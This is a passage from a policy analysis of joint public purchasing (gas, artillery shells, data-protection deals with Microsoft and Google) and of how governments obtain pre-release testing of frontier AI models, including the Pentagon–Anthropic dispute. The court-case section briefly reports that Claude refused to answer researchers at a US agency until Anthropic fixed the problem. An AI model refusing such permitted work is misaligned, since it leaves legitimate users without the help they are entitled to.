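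Eurogas said gas companies could not form buying consortiums without exemptions from EU competition law, which limits agreements between rivals. The Commission signed non-binding joint statements with the United States, Norway and Canada, and memorandums with Egypt, Israel and Azerbaijan, but the auditors found that it lacked the tools and legal powers to achieve its aims through diplomacy with gas-producing countries. A joint statement with the United States on access to AI models could raise the same problem, since it would not oblige any American developer to sell.

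### The promise of a million shells

In March 2023 EU governments approved a €2 billion plan to send Ukraine one million 155-millimetre artillery shells within 12 months, as Euronews reports. Half the money was to reimburse governments that donated shells from their own stocks. The other half was for new shells that governments would order together, either through the European Defence Agency, an EU body that supports joint military projects, or through a group led by one country. The third part of the plan was to expand production, for which the EU adopted the Act in Support of Ammunition Production in July 2023, with €500 million for manufacturers.

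Governments first donated shells from their stocks because those already existed. By mid-November, they had sent 300,000 and were still placing joint orders, according to ANSA's *Germany says EU won't hit 1 million shell target for Ukraine* (2023). Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said the EU would miss its target and that those who had urged caution were right.

The EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, gave most of the later figures:

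| Date | Shells delivered |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2023 | 300,000 |
| 31 January 2024 | 330,000 |
| Late March 2024 (the deadline) | about 500,000 |
| 11 November 2024 | more than 980,000 |

These totals are approximate. When Borrell gave the January figure, he warned that not all member states had reported, according to the EU diplomatic service's transcript, *Informal Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)*, so some of the jump by March could reflect late reports. The Kyiv Independent's *Borrell confirms EU delivery of 500,000 shells to Ukraine* mentions another 400,000 shells due through commercial contracts, which did not count as donations. The totals also combine shells from stocks with new ones, so they don't show how many came from joint orders.

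The joint orders started slowly. The European Defence Agency had negotiated framework agreements with manufacturers, but in December 2023 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that governments had ordered only about 60,000 shells under them. Their total orders were larger because they also bought through their own contracts. MIA's *Top EU diplomat admits failure to deliver 1 million shells to Ukraine* (2024) reports that 630,000 shells were in production in January 2024, based on data from member states. Even so, a framework agreement that governments rarely use gives a manufacturer little reason to hire workers or build another production line.

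In November 2024 Borrell said the deadline had been missed because the partners had not been able to predict real production capacity, according to Mohylevets in *The EU has already handed Ukraine more than 980,000 shells*. Similarly, joint vaccine contracts could not make up for doses that manufacturers had failed to produce. Exports were also a problem. In November 2023 Borrell had said that European manufacturers were exporting about 40% of their output to other countries, and suggested that Ukraine should come first. Governments could have sent Ukraine more shells from the same factories if they had persuaded manufacturers or their customers to postpone some of those exports.

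A firm order can still increase supply over several years, because a manufacturer is more likely to pay for a new production line if customers have committed to buying its output. But the EU set a 12-month deadline, and many orders came after more than half of that time had passed. If production capacity was likely to limit supply, governments needed to place long-term orders first and then set the delivery date.

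AI developers can supply an existing model to another ministry without a new production line, but they need computing capacity. When a developer is already short of capacity, a joint order could get governments served sooner only if the contract gave them priority. Otherwise the governments would have to wait for new data centres, as Ukraine had to wait for shells.

Governments could win the right to more safety tests than they have the staff to carry out. For example, a coalition might be allowed to test 12 models a year when its members employ only enough specialists to test four. Members could start by sharing the evaluators, methods and results they already have, which is the nearest equivalent to donating shells from stock. They would also need to hire and train more people before the new testing rights began.

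### Should the coalition buy only from its own producers?

Governments spent weeks arguing over where the jointly ordered shells could come from. France in particular wanted EU money to strengthen European industry, while other governments cared more about getting ammunition to Ukraine quickly. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, publicly complained about the delay. In May 2023 the governments compromised, agreeing that the EU would fund joint orders from manufacturers based in the EU or Norway, which could use suppliers elsewhere.

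France had a reasonable long-term case for excluding foreign suppliers. Europe would need ammunition after the war, and money spent abroad would not build factories at home. But the plan was supposed to deliver within a year, and the rule shut out suppliers that had shells available sooner.

The Czech government instead looked for shells outside the EU. In February 2024 President Petr Pavel said his country had found 800,000 that could reach Ukraine within weeks if others paid for them. Czech officials and companies arranged the purchases, and countries including Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Canada contributed money. Participants did not have to agree on a common industrial policy or wait for new European factories.

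Czech Prime Minister Petr Fiala said the initiative would deliver 500,000 shells by the end of 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU has supplied Ukraine with over 980,000 shells, Borrell says* (2024). Mohylevets reports that Borrell thought it was working, but more slowly than expected. Shells in a foreign warehouse still need a seller's consent, an export licence and transport, and other buyers may want them too. The initiative therefore didn't meet its first timetable either, but it added a source of supply that the EU's joint orders had ruled out.

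The same choice would be harder for AI. A European coalition that refused to buy from foreign developers would exclude every leading frontier laboratory. It could use the money to support a European developer, but it would go without frontier AI for now. A coalition that bought worldwide could get a frontier model sooner and might use competition between developers to ask for safety terms, but it would still depend on foreign companies. A coalition could also pursue the two aims separately by buying the best available model on a short contract and funding European alternatives from another budget.

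Excluding a supplier for security reasons also reduces the buyers' bargaining power. The EU accepted this when it kept Russian gas off AggregateEU, because dependence on Russia was the problem it wanted to solve. If an AI coalition excluded Chinese models on similar grounds, American developers would know that it had fewer alternative suppliers.

### Joint purchases under SAFE

The EU's largest attempt to encourage joint defence buying is Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which governments adopted in May 2025 under the same emergency article as the gas regulation. It offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for military equipment, including ammunition. Nineteen governments applied, and their requests used up the full amount. The Commission borrows the money on financial markets and lends it on with long repayment periods, which attracts governments that would pay more to borrow alone.

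A borrower normally has to buy with at least one partner: another EU member, Ukraine, or a non-EU country in the European Economic Area, such as Norway. Governments could also borrow for purchases they made alone until 30 May 2026, because joint contracts take time to negotiate. The size of the loans is therefore a poor measure of joint buying, just as the amount of gas matched was a poor measure of the amount bought. Payments can continue until 2030, so it is too early to tell whether joint orders under SAFE have brought lower prices or faster deliveries.

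SAFE gives governments a reason to cooperate that AggregateEU lacked. A government that wants a cheap SAFE loan for a new purchase must now find a partner, while a gas company lost nothing by leaving AggregateEU and buying alone. An AI coalition could similarly offer EU money for AI services only to ministries that bought through the joint contract. Members that left would lose the subsidy, which they might accept more easily than a fine for making a side deal.

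A minimum of two buyers would be too low to secure safety terms, however. Two of the six governments in the example could threaten the developer with a loss of only €10 million, half the cost of the test. A subsidy open to any pair of governments could split the coalition into three pairs, each too small to obtain the test. A scheme meant to secure safety terms would have to reserve the subsidy for one large contract that included those terms.

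SAFE also normally limits components from outside the EU, Ukraine and the European Economic Area to 35% of a product's cost. Other countries can negotiate wider access for their companies. Talks with the UK broke down in November 2025 over how much the British government should pay, but Canada reached an agreement the next month. A similar dispute would hurt an AI coalition, because the UK could bring some of the most experienced government testers of frontier models. The other members might do better to accept those testers as part of the UK's contribution than to insist on a large payment.

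## How did Dutch and EU buyers win data protection terms from Microsoft and Google?

In 2019 the Dutch central government persuaded Microsoft to stop using data about civil servants' work in Office for purposes it chose itself. Two years later, Dutch schools and universities won similar terms from Google. The EU institutions also bought Microsoft's software through one joint licence, but they did not fix the licence's main defects until 2025, after their data protection regulator had ordered the European Commission to act. An AI purchase would resemble these cases more than the purchase of vaccines or artillery shells, because the suppliers were large American software companies and the buyers wanted them to change their conduct rather than supply more.

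### How the Dutch government negotiates

The Dutch government's Strategic Supplier Management office (SLM Rijk) has negotiated with Microsoft for the whole central government since 2014. It is part of the Ministry of Justice and Security and now also deals with Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and European cloud providers, according to Digital Government's *SLM Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and EU CSPs*. Its main Microsoft contract works like a framework agreement, with standard terms for every government body that buys under it.

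SLM Rijk bases its privacy demands on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry one out before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Assessors record which data the software collects, who receives them and why, then rate the risks and propose ways to reduce them. If the organisation can't remove a high risk on its own, it must consult the data protection authority. SLM Rijk commissions one assessment of the software, so each ministry only has to assess its own use of it.

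The disputes with both companies were mainly about the GDPR's distinction between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor may use them only as the controller instructs. SLM Rijk wanted the government to be the controller and the supplier to be a processor.

### What did Microsoft change?

SLM Rijk hired a Dutch consultancy, Privacy Company, to examine the Office software on about 300,000 government workstations, and published the results in November 2018. Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* describes how Office was sending Microsoft a stream of data about what each person did, such as pressing backspace several times in a row. If someone looked up a word in the online spelling checker, Microsoft also collected the sentences before and after it.

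Microsoft told the assessors that Office sent 23,000 to 25,000 types of event, compared with at most 1,200 for Windows 10, and that 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with the data. Users could not inspect the data or stop Office from sending it. Microsoft kept the data for 30 days to 18 months, or longer if it thought that was necessary. It also decided how to use the data, so Privacy Company concluded that it was acting as a data controller. The assessors identified eight high risks.

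Microsoft had agreed to an improvement plan before SLM Rijk published the assessment. On the day of publication, administrators received settings that reduced the data flow. The two sides then negotiated a binding contract in April and May 2019. PONT Data&Privacy's *Memo* (2019) reproduces SLM Rijk's summary of it. Microsoft became a data processor and could use the data only to provide and improve the service, keep it up to date and keep it secure. It could not use the data for profiling, data analytics, market research or advertising unless the government asked it to. An independent auditor chosen by SLM Rijk could inspect its systems. SLM Rijk put these terms in the highest-ranking contract so that no lower-level agreement could change them.

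Privacy Company tested the software again in mid-2019. It found that the measures had dealt with the eight risks in the installed version of Office, as long as administrators chose the recommended settings. But the two lowest data collection settings differed little, although Microsoft had said the lower one sent no diagnostic data about use of the installed software. Microsoft then explained that it always collected two further types of data.

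The browser version and the phone apps still carried five high risks, according to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019). Three of the iPhone apps sent data to an American marketing company specialising in predicting people's behaviour. SLM Rijk advised government bodies not to use the browser version or the apps for the time being. The new terms did not yet cover Windows 10 either, though SLM Rijk accepted its use at the lowest data setting. Without the second round of tests, officials could easily have assumed that the contract had solved the problem for every version of Office.

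### How one buyer's terms reached other customers

Microsoft made the technical changes available to its business customers worldwide, but the new contract terms at first applied only to the Dutch central government. In November 2019 it announced that it would offer terms based on the Dutch contract to all commercial customers, public and private, from early 2020. Microsoft advertised in *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* (2019) that no other major cloud provider offered such terms.

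The worldwide version seems to have been looser than the terms SLM Rijk had described. Under it, Microsoft would act as a controller for some administrative purposes, such as account management and financial reporting. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found six such purposes in the standard terms of January 2020. It questioned why Microsoft would need personal data from EU institutions to decide on staff bonuses.

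### How did Dutch schools get terms from Google?

SLM Rijk wanted Google's office software as a possible alternative to Microsoft's. Privacy Company examined it and found ten high privacy risks (*Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace*, 2021). Google considered itself the controller of data about how people used the service. It listed 17 purposes for the data and could change the list at will, although it had agreed not to use the data for advertising, profiling, data analytics or market research.

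A parallel assessment for two universities reached similar results in July 2020. SURF and SIVON, cooperatives that help universities and schools buy technology, negotiated with Google alongside SLM Rijk. These talks had removed only two of the ten risks by February 2021, according to *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education* (Nas and Terra, 2021).

The buyers then turned to the Dutch data protection authority, which advised schools and universities on 31 May 2021 to stop using Google Workspace by 21 August, when the new school year began, unless Google resolved the high risks. The authority also advised the central government, which had not yet started using the software, not to start, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021).

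Just over half of Dutch primary schools and about a third of secondary schools used Google Workspace. Following the authority's advice would have forced their administrators to install new software over the summer holiday, after a year of online teaching. The education ministers announced a deal on 8 July, 38 days after the advice.

Google agreed to become a processor for the usage data and to replace the 17 purposes with three fixed ones. It promised to publish more documentation and build a tool that would let administrators check the documentation against the data Google held. The terms covered both the free and the paid versions. Google said it would deal with the high risks before the school year began, but some measures would take longer. For example, schools would get better tools by the end of 2022 for answering pupils' requests to see their data. Google also promised a version of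 its Chrome browser and Chromebook laptops for which it would act as a processor.

Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021) shows that schools had to do some of the work themselves. Each had to sign the new amendment, change a long list of settings and carry out its own assessment. Schools also had to block pupils from using services such as YouTube and Maps with their school accounts, because Google remained the controller for those services and allowed itself to process data for 33 broad commercial purposes.

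In March 2023 the authority again asked for clarity before the next school year. That July the education ministry concluded that schools could keep using Google Workspace and said they would learn how to get the new version of Chrome (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief resultaten DPIA op Google Workspace for Education en Chromebooks*, 2023). A check of the government version followed in May 2024. Google had removed nine high risks or reduced them to low ones, but the assessors also found five new uses of data that could create high risks (Nas and Terra, *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise*, 2024), which a check of only the original list would have missed.

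Google's concessions also spread to other customers. In June 2022, the company announced that it intended to offer cloud customers stronger contractual commitments on usage data, citing its work with the Dutch government (Crandall, 2022, *Introducing new commitments on the processing of service data*).

### Has the method reached AI?

SLM Rijk has since used the same method with other cloud services. Amazon dealt with seven high risks after negotiations, and in July 2026 SLM Rijk found no known high risks in Google Cloud for government bodies that take the recommended measures (Tarre, 2026, *Dutch review clears Google Cloud for public sector use*).

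The assessments now also cover AI. In 2023, the government advertised for a contractor to carry out future assessments and described AI as an important part of the work in its notice on TED, the EU's website for public tenders. It expected only three assessments and three technical checks a year, so AI features compete for review with everything else that Microsoft, Google and Amazon release.

This method works for some questions about an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draft text from a user's emails and files. Assessors can ask where the prompts and answers go, how long the supplier keeps them and whether it trains models on them. But a data protection assessment isn't designed to find out whether the underlying model could help someone plan a cyberattack. To find that out, a coalition would need different experts and much deeper access to the model.

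### Why did the EU institutions take longer?

The EU institutions had also pooled their demand. A single licence, signed in 2018, covered the Microsoft products that more than 45,000 staff used. But the EDPS found that Microsoft could change many of its data protection terms without the institutions' agreement (*Outcome of own-initiative investigation into EU institutions' use of Microsoft products*, 2020).

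The institutions had negotiated their own amendments, but the licence also incorporated Microsoft's standard terms, which the company updated regularly. It was unclear which would prevail if the amendments and the standard terms conflicted. In January 2020 Microsoft moved important data protection terms into a new document that the licence did not mention, so the institutions could no longer be sure that those terms applied to them.

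The institutions also had weak rights to check Microsoft's conduct. Microsoft chose and paid the auditors for its yearly security audits, and the contract did not specify how far the audits would cover data protection. If an institution objected to a new subcontractor, it could only cancel the service, or the whole suite if the service was part of one. The EDPS thought this remedy could be meaningless in practice because the institutions might have no realistic alternative.

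The EDPS recommended putting the negotiated terms in the contract document that overrides the others and allowing changes only by agreement, much as the Dutch had done. It also encouraged public buyers to work together through a group called The Hague Forum. According to Channelweb's *Microsoft contracts with EU raises 'serious concerns' about data privacy*, the aim was to set standard contracts collectively instead of accepting the suppliers' terms.

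The institutions signed a new licence in 2021, but it still did not specify clearly enough which data Microsoft could collect and why. The EDPS opened a second investigation that May. In March 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission had broken several rules. It gave the Commission until 9 December to comply and to stop data from its use of Microsoft 365 from flowing to countries without EU-approved data protection, according to EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024). The order bound the Commission as the customer, but the Commission needed Microsoft's help to comply. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, as heise online's *Microsoft 365* (2024) reports.

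The Commission and Microsoft also changed the contract and the service. The Commission specified which types of data could be processed, for what purposes, and to which countries they could be sent, and it gave Microsoft and its subcontractors binding instructions. Microsoft finished its "EU Data Boundary", which keeps more of the processing in Europe, and accepted tighter limits on when it could disclose data to authorities. The supervisor closed the case on 11 July 2025 and informed the Commission in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025).

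The Commission made the improved terms available to other EU bodies that use the licence. However, the regulator, the EDPS, had examined only the rules at issue in its 2024 decision. It stressed in *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) that closing the case did not confirm that the Commission complied with all the other rules.

### Which ingredient did the work?

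Pooled demand, data protection law, published evidence and a threat to leave could each explain the concessions. Buyers had pooled their demand and were covered by similar data protection law in all the negotiations below, so neither factor can explain why only some succeeded.

| Negotiation | Published findings? | Regulator's deadline? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch government and Microsoft, 2018–2019 | Yes | No | Eight high risks in installed Office dealt with |
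| Dutch schools and Google, to February 2021 | No | No | Two of ten high risks removed |
| Dutch schools and Google, June–July 2021 | Yes | Yes | Deal on the other eight |
| EU institutions and Microsoft, 2020–2021 | Yes | No | New licence still broke the rules |
| Commission and Microsoft, 2024–2025 | Yes | Yes | Violations remedied |

The regulator's deadline is the best explanation for the concessions. Google negotiated with the same buyers about the same risks before and after the regulator's advice, and conceded far more afterwards. The comparison isn't perfect, because SURF and SIVON published the universities' assessment in the same month as the advice. But Google had known the findings since the previous summer, so new information alone is unlikely to have changed its position. The EU institutions' experience also supports this explanation, since published recommendations in 2020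 achieved less than an order did in 2024.

Many Dutch schools could use Google's free version, so lost revenue from them can't fully explain the company's reaction. Google may have worried more that regulators elsewhere in Europe would apply the same law and reach the same conclusion. That would have put many more customers at risk and hurt Google's chances of selling to the Dutch government, which was looking for an alternative to Microsoft.

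The law also made it harder for suppliers to split the buyers. A discount from Google would not have solved a school's legal problem, because the cheaper service would still have broken the rules. An AI coalition could achieve a similar effect by barring members from using a model until the coalition's evaluators have tested it, if members could not easily waive the rule.

Microsoft's 2019 concessions show that buyers can win better terms without a formal deadline. The Dutch authority had already found in 2017 that Windows 10 broke data protection law, and had obtained changes, so Microsoft had reason to take the findings about Office seriously. Other European customers also had to comply with the GDPR, which made the improvements useful to Microsoft beyond the Dutch contract. But the government's threat to leave was weak, because Privacy Company had suggested only that the government consider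 a trial of other software.

That threat remained weak for years. When the Dutch tax authority later decided to move much of its digital workplace to Microsoft's cloud, the responsible minister said no European alternative met the requirements, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch government criticised over reliance on Microsoft cloud*. The Dutch government did not sign its first deal with a European cloud provider, Germany's STACKIT, until April 2026, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government turns to German cloud provider to cut US reliance* (2026).

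Joint purchasing still mattered because it gave the Dutch buyers a permanent team that could pay for technical tests, recognise a weak clause and return to the supplier year after year. A small ministry would have struggled to find out what data Office was sending to Microsoft, let alone check whether Microsoft had stopped collecting it. However, none of these cases shows what a single ministry would have obtained alone.

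### What did the buyers not obtain?

None of the contracts put the data beyond the reach of American law. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data*, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. The Commission's amended contract still allows exceptional transfers, for important reasons of public interest, to certain countries whose data protection the EU has not approved.

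The buyers obtained limits on the use of their own data, settings to switch features off and the right to check compliance. They did not gain control over which products the companies developed or when the companies released them. The restriction on the purposes for which data could be used came closest to a term on AI development. In 2018 Microsoft had listed support for machine learning among its uses of Office data, and the Dutch contract removed it from the permitted purposes. The standard terms that the EDPS examined in 2020 were too vague to settle whether Microsoft could train AI systems on customers' data.

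### Are data terms easier to win than terms on AI development?

Data protection terms are probably easier to win than changes to how a developer trains a model, partly because the law already gives buyers much of what they ask for. Under the GDPR, a customer may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and its contract must include audit rights. SLM Rijk could therefore present its demands as conditions for using the software lawfully. A coalition that asked for changes to training would usually have no comparable legal duty to cite.

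Buyers can also check many data terms from outside. Privacy Company could examine the traffic leaving a computer and compare it with Microsoft's explanations. But nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whether the developer protected the model's weights or skipped a safety test during training, so checking such promises requires access to the company's staff, records and unreleased models.

A supplier can often limit a data protection term to the customer that demands it, for example by switching off data collection on that government's computers. But changing how a model is trained affects every customer, so one coalition's business may be too small to cover the cost.

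The difference is smaller than it appears, however. Google had to change its systems significantly to become a processor, and Microsoft altered Office for business customers around the world. Both made these changes for buyers that accounted for a tiny part of their sales. Both also accepted audits, which are closer to pre-deployment testing than to a change in training, because the supplier lets others inspect its systems but keeps control of the product. The EDPS thought that one audit could satisfy several customers. A coalition could similarly offer an AI developer one shared test.

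## What have governments obtained from AI developers without buying together?

British and American officials already test frontier models before release. Developers agreed to this voluntarily, and neither government had to buy anything to get access. A buying coalition would have to improve on this, either by getting access for governments that don't have it or by preventing developers from withdrawing access at will.

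### How do the US and UK get access?

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, tests frontier AI models. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the two older partnerships continue under updated memoranda.

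CAISI may evaluate a model before its public release and again afterwards, concentrating on abilities that matter for national security. Developers frequently give it versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. A public chatbot will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, and a tester who sees only refusals can't tell what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join in, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

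By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The figure seems to include tests after release, so it doesn't show how many models CAISI saw in advance. It also doesn't show how often developers changed anything as a result. NIST describes any product improvements as voluntary, and mentions no power to delay a release, no penalty for a developer that withholds a model, and no purchase.

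In return, specialists with access to classified information look for weaknesses that the developers' own staff might miss. Cooperation may also help a company avoid stricter rules. Axios notes that the May announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release, and companies have an obvious interest in showing that voluntary testing works.

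Such an arrangement depends heavily on the government in power. CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and people had expected the administration to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development. CAISI kept testing, but a foreign government that relied on its results would have had no say in whether it did.

The UK's AI Security Institute has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the minister responsible for the institute, said many other countries were extremely interested in learning from its work.

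The UK is a much smaller customer than the United States or the EU as a whole, so its spending can't explain the access AI developers give it. The skill of its evaluators is a better explanation. This suggests that a coalition may gain as much access by hiring good testers as by adding another ministry's subscriptions.

### What are the UK's memoranda worth?

The UK has also signed broader memoranda with three developers. In February 2025, Anthropic and the government agreed to explore how Claude could improve public services and to work with the AI Security Institute on the risks of advanced models. In July, OpenAI agreed to share more technical information with the institute and consider investing in British computing infrastructure, while the government agreed to look for uses of OpenAI's models in public services. In December, Google DeepMind promised British scientists priority access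 to some of its research tools and agreed to do safety research with the institute.

None of the three memoranda is legally binding, so the UK government couldn't claim damages if OpenAI shared less information than expected. Even a binding promise to "explore" something would be easy to keep. If a developer disappoints the government, the UK can only cool the relationship, which the developer would care about to the extent that it hopes for British contracts, data centres or favourable rules.

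The UK gives something in return for its access, though not under a purchase contract. This would complicate British membership of a coalition, because a government with a friendly memorandum has more to lose by threatening the developer, and the developer can offer other members similar memoranda as side deals. Kendall also stressed that working with other middle powers should not weaken the UK's relationship with the United States.

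Malta, Greece and Estonia sought ChatGPT for their citizens or schools, as described earlier, rather than a role in testing it. In May 2026 Australia signed an agreement with the UK to share expertise on AI risks and on how to test AI systems, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its own AI Safety Institute at the time. British experts can shorten that work considerably, but no developer is a party to the agreement, so Australia still needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

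### What did the US government get as a buyer?

The US General Services Administration (GSA) buys centrally for federal agencies. In August 2025 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which each offered their products to agencies for $1. Google asked for 47 cents per agency.

These prices were closer to free samples than to volume discounts. The developers wanted federal employees to get used to their products and could hope to charge normal prices later. A coalition could hardly get a price below $1, but it might not need to, since a developer might make a similar offer to any government it wanted as a customer. An agency that cancels a $1 contract also takes almost no current revenue from the developer, so its leverage comes from what it might spend in the future.

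In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department was using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial product, and the department could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations.

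Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could kill without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the department used the model. The US government, buying alone, had thus obtained a good deal of privacy from its supplier and looser rules than other customers had.

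### Why did the Pentagon fall out with Anthropic?

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI would make possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

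The demand soon became general policy. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. In March the GSA proposed a clause for civilian purchases that would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or it might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

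Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

The original contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of the $65 billion annual run rate that Reuters reported for Anthropic that summer. The punitive measures would have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, according to evidence the government did not rebut. Anthropic still kept its two limits, perhaps partly because it expected to win in court.

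A coalition that can withdraw only its own spending would have much less leverage, so it should not expect to change a developer's position on anything the company considers a founding principle. Testing is a more promising request because the leading developers already accept it from two governments.

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If he was right, the Pentagon also had the advantage of being able to choose among several developers that would accept fewer restrictions. A safety-minded coalition might lack that advantage, because it may struggle to find even one developer that will accept a demanding new safety term.

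Foreign governments would have gained little from the limits Anthropic was defending. The ban on mass surveillance covered Americans, and the usage policy explicitly allowed some intelligence work abroad. A coalition that wanted its own citizens protected would have to ask for that. An American developer that agreed would struggle to accept the Pentagon's clause, because surveillance of foreigners can be lawful under US law, so the coalition's business would have to be worth more to the developer than the Pentagon's.

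### Where do the court cases stand?

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it under two different laws. The courts reached opposite results:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
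| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Blocks the wider ban | Lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government had first suggested that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door, but later conceded that the company had no such access once the model was in use. Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts, but her ruling prevents it from punishing Anthropic across the rest of the economy.

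The appeals court interpreted the second law more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even without hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. That agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to solve the problem. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that this law also required malicious intent.

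Both rulings remain in force, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, but the California injunction blocks the broader measures. Contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop using it there if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases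 since 2018 in which the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings.

If the ruling stands, American developers will have reason to be careful about restrictions that apply to every customer. A developer that promised a foreign coalition it would forbid certain military uses worldwide could lose its Pentagon business. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the same reasoning could apply to a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government for not paying its bills.

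Testing before release doesn't raise this problem, and the dispute did not stop it. In May, while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic from its contracts, a government spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnership with the company was continuing. But if developers offer testing for reasons that have little to do with sales, a coalition may not get much more of it by placing a larger order.

### Who could use the most powerful models in 2026?

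Governments outside the United States learned in June 2026 that they could lose access to a model even when its developer wanted to sell it to them. On 29 May, G7 digital ministers had agreed in Paris on commitments about AI safety and digital resilience, according to the UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026). In June, a US order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports that the US government had also blocked or delayed foreign access to OpenAI's latest model.

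Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission that the order had cut off a market of 450 million people overnight. He proposed persuading Anthropic to move its headquarters to the EU. The Decoder considered this unrealistic, partly because the company would have to fear retaliation from the Trump administration.

G7 governments then discussed access to the models, and foreign users later regained it. The talks may not have caused this, since the American developers were losing foreign sales and had their own reasons to want the restrictions lifted.

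Joint purchasing might have helped through those sales. The Decoder notes that American developers count on European revenue to pay for training and data centres, which gives Europe a little leverage. The more a developer earns abroad, the harder it is likely to lobby Washington against another cut-off. But a coalition's contract could not have made Anthropic disobey its own government. The coalition would have had to rely on the company to change the government's mind, and in spring 2026 Anthropic was in a poor position to do that.

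Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (10 September 2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had gained access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected partners three months earlier. ENISA could now use the model to look for weaknesses in European systems, but the access came too late for pre-deployment testing because other organisations had been using the model all summer.

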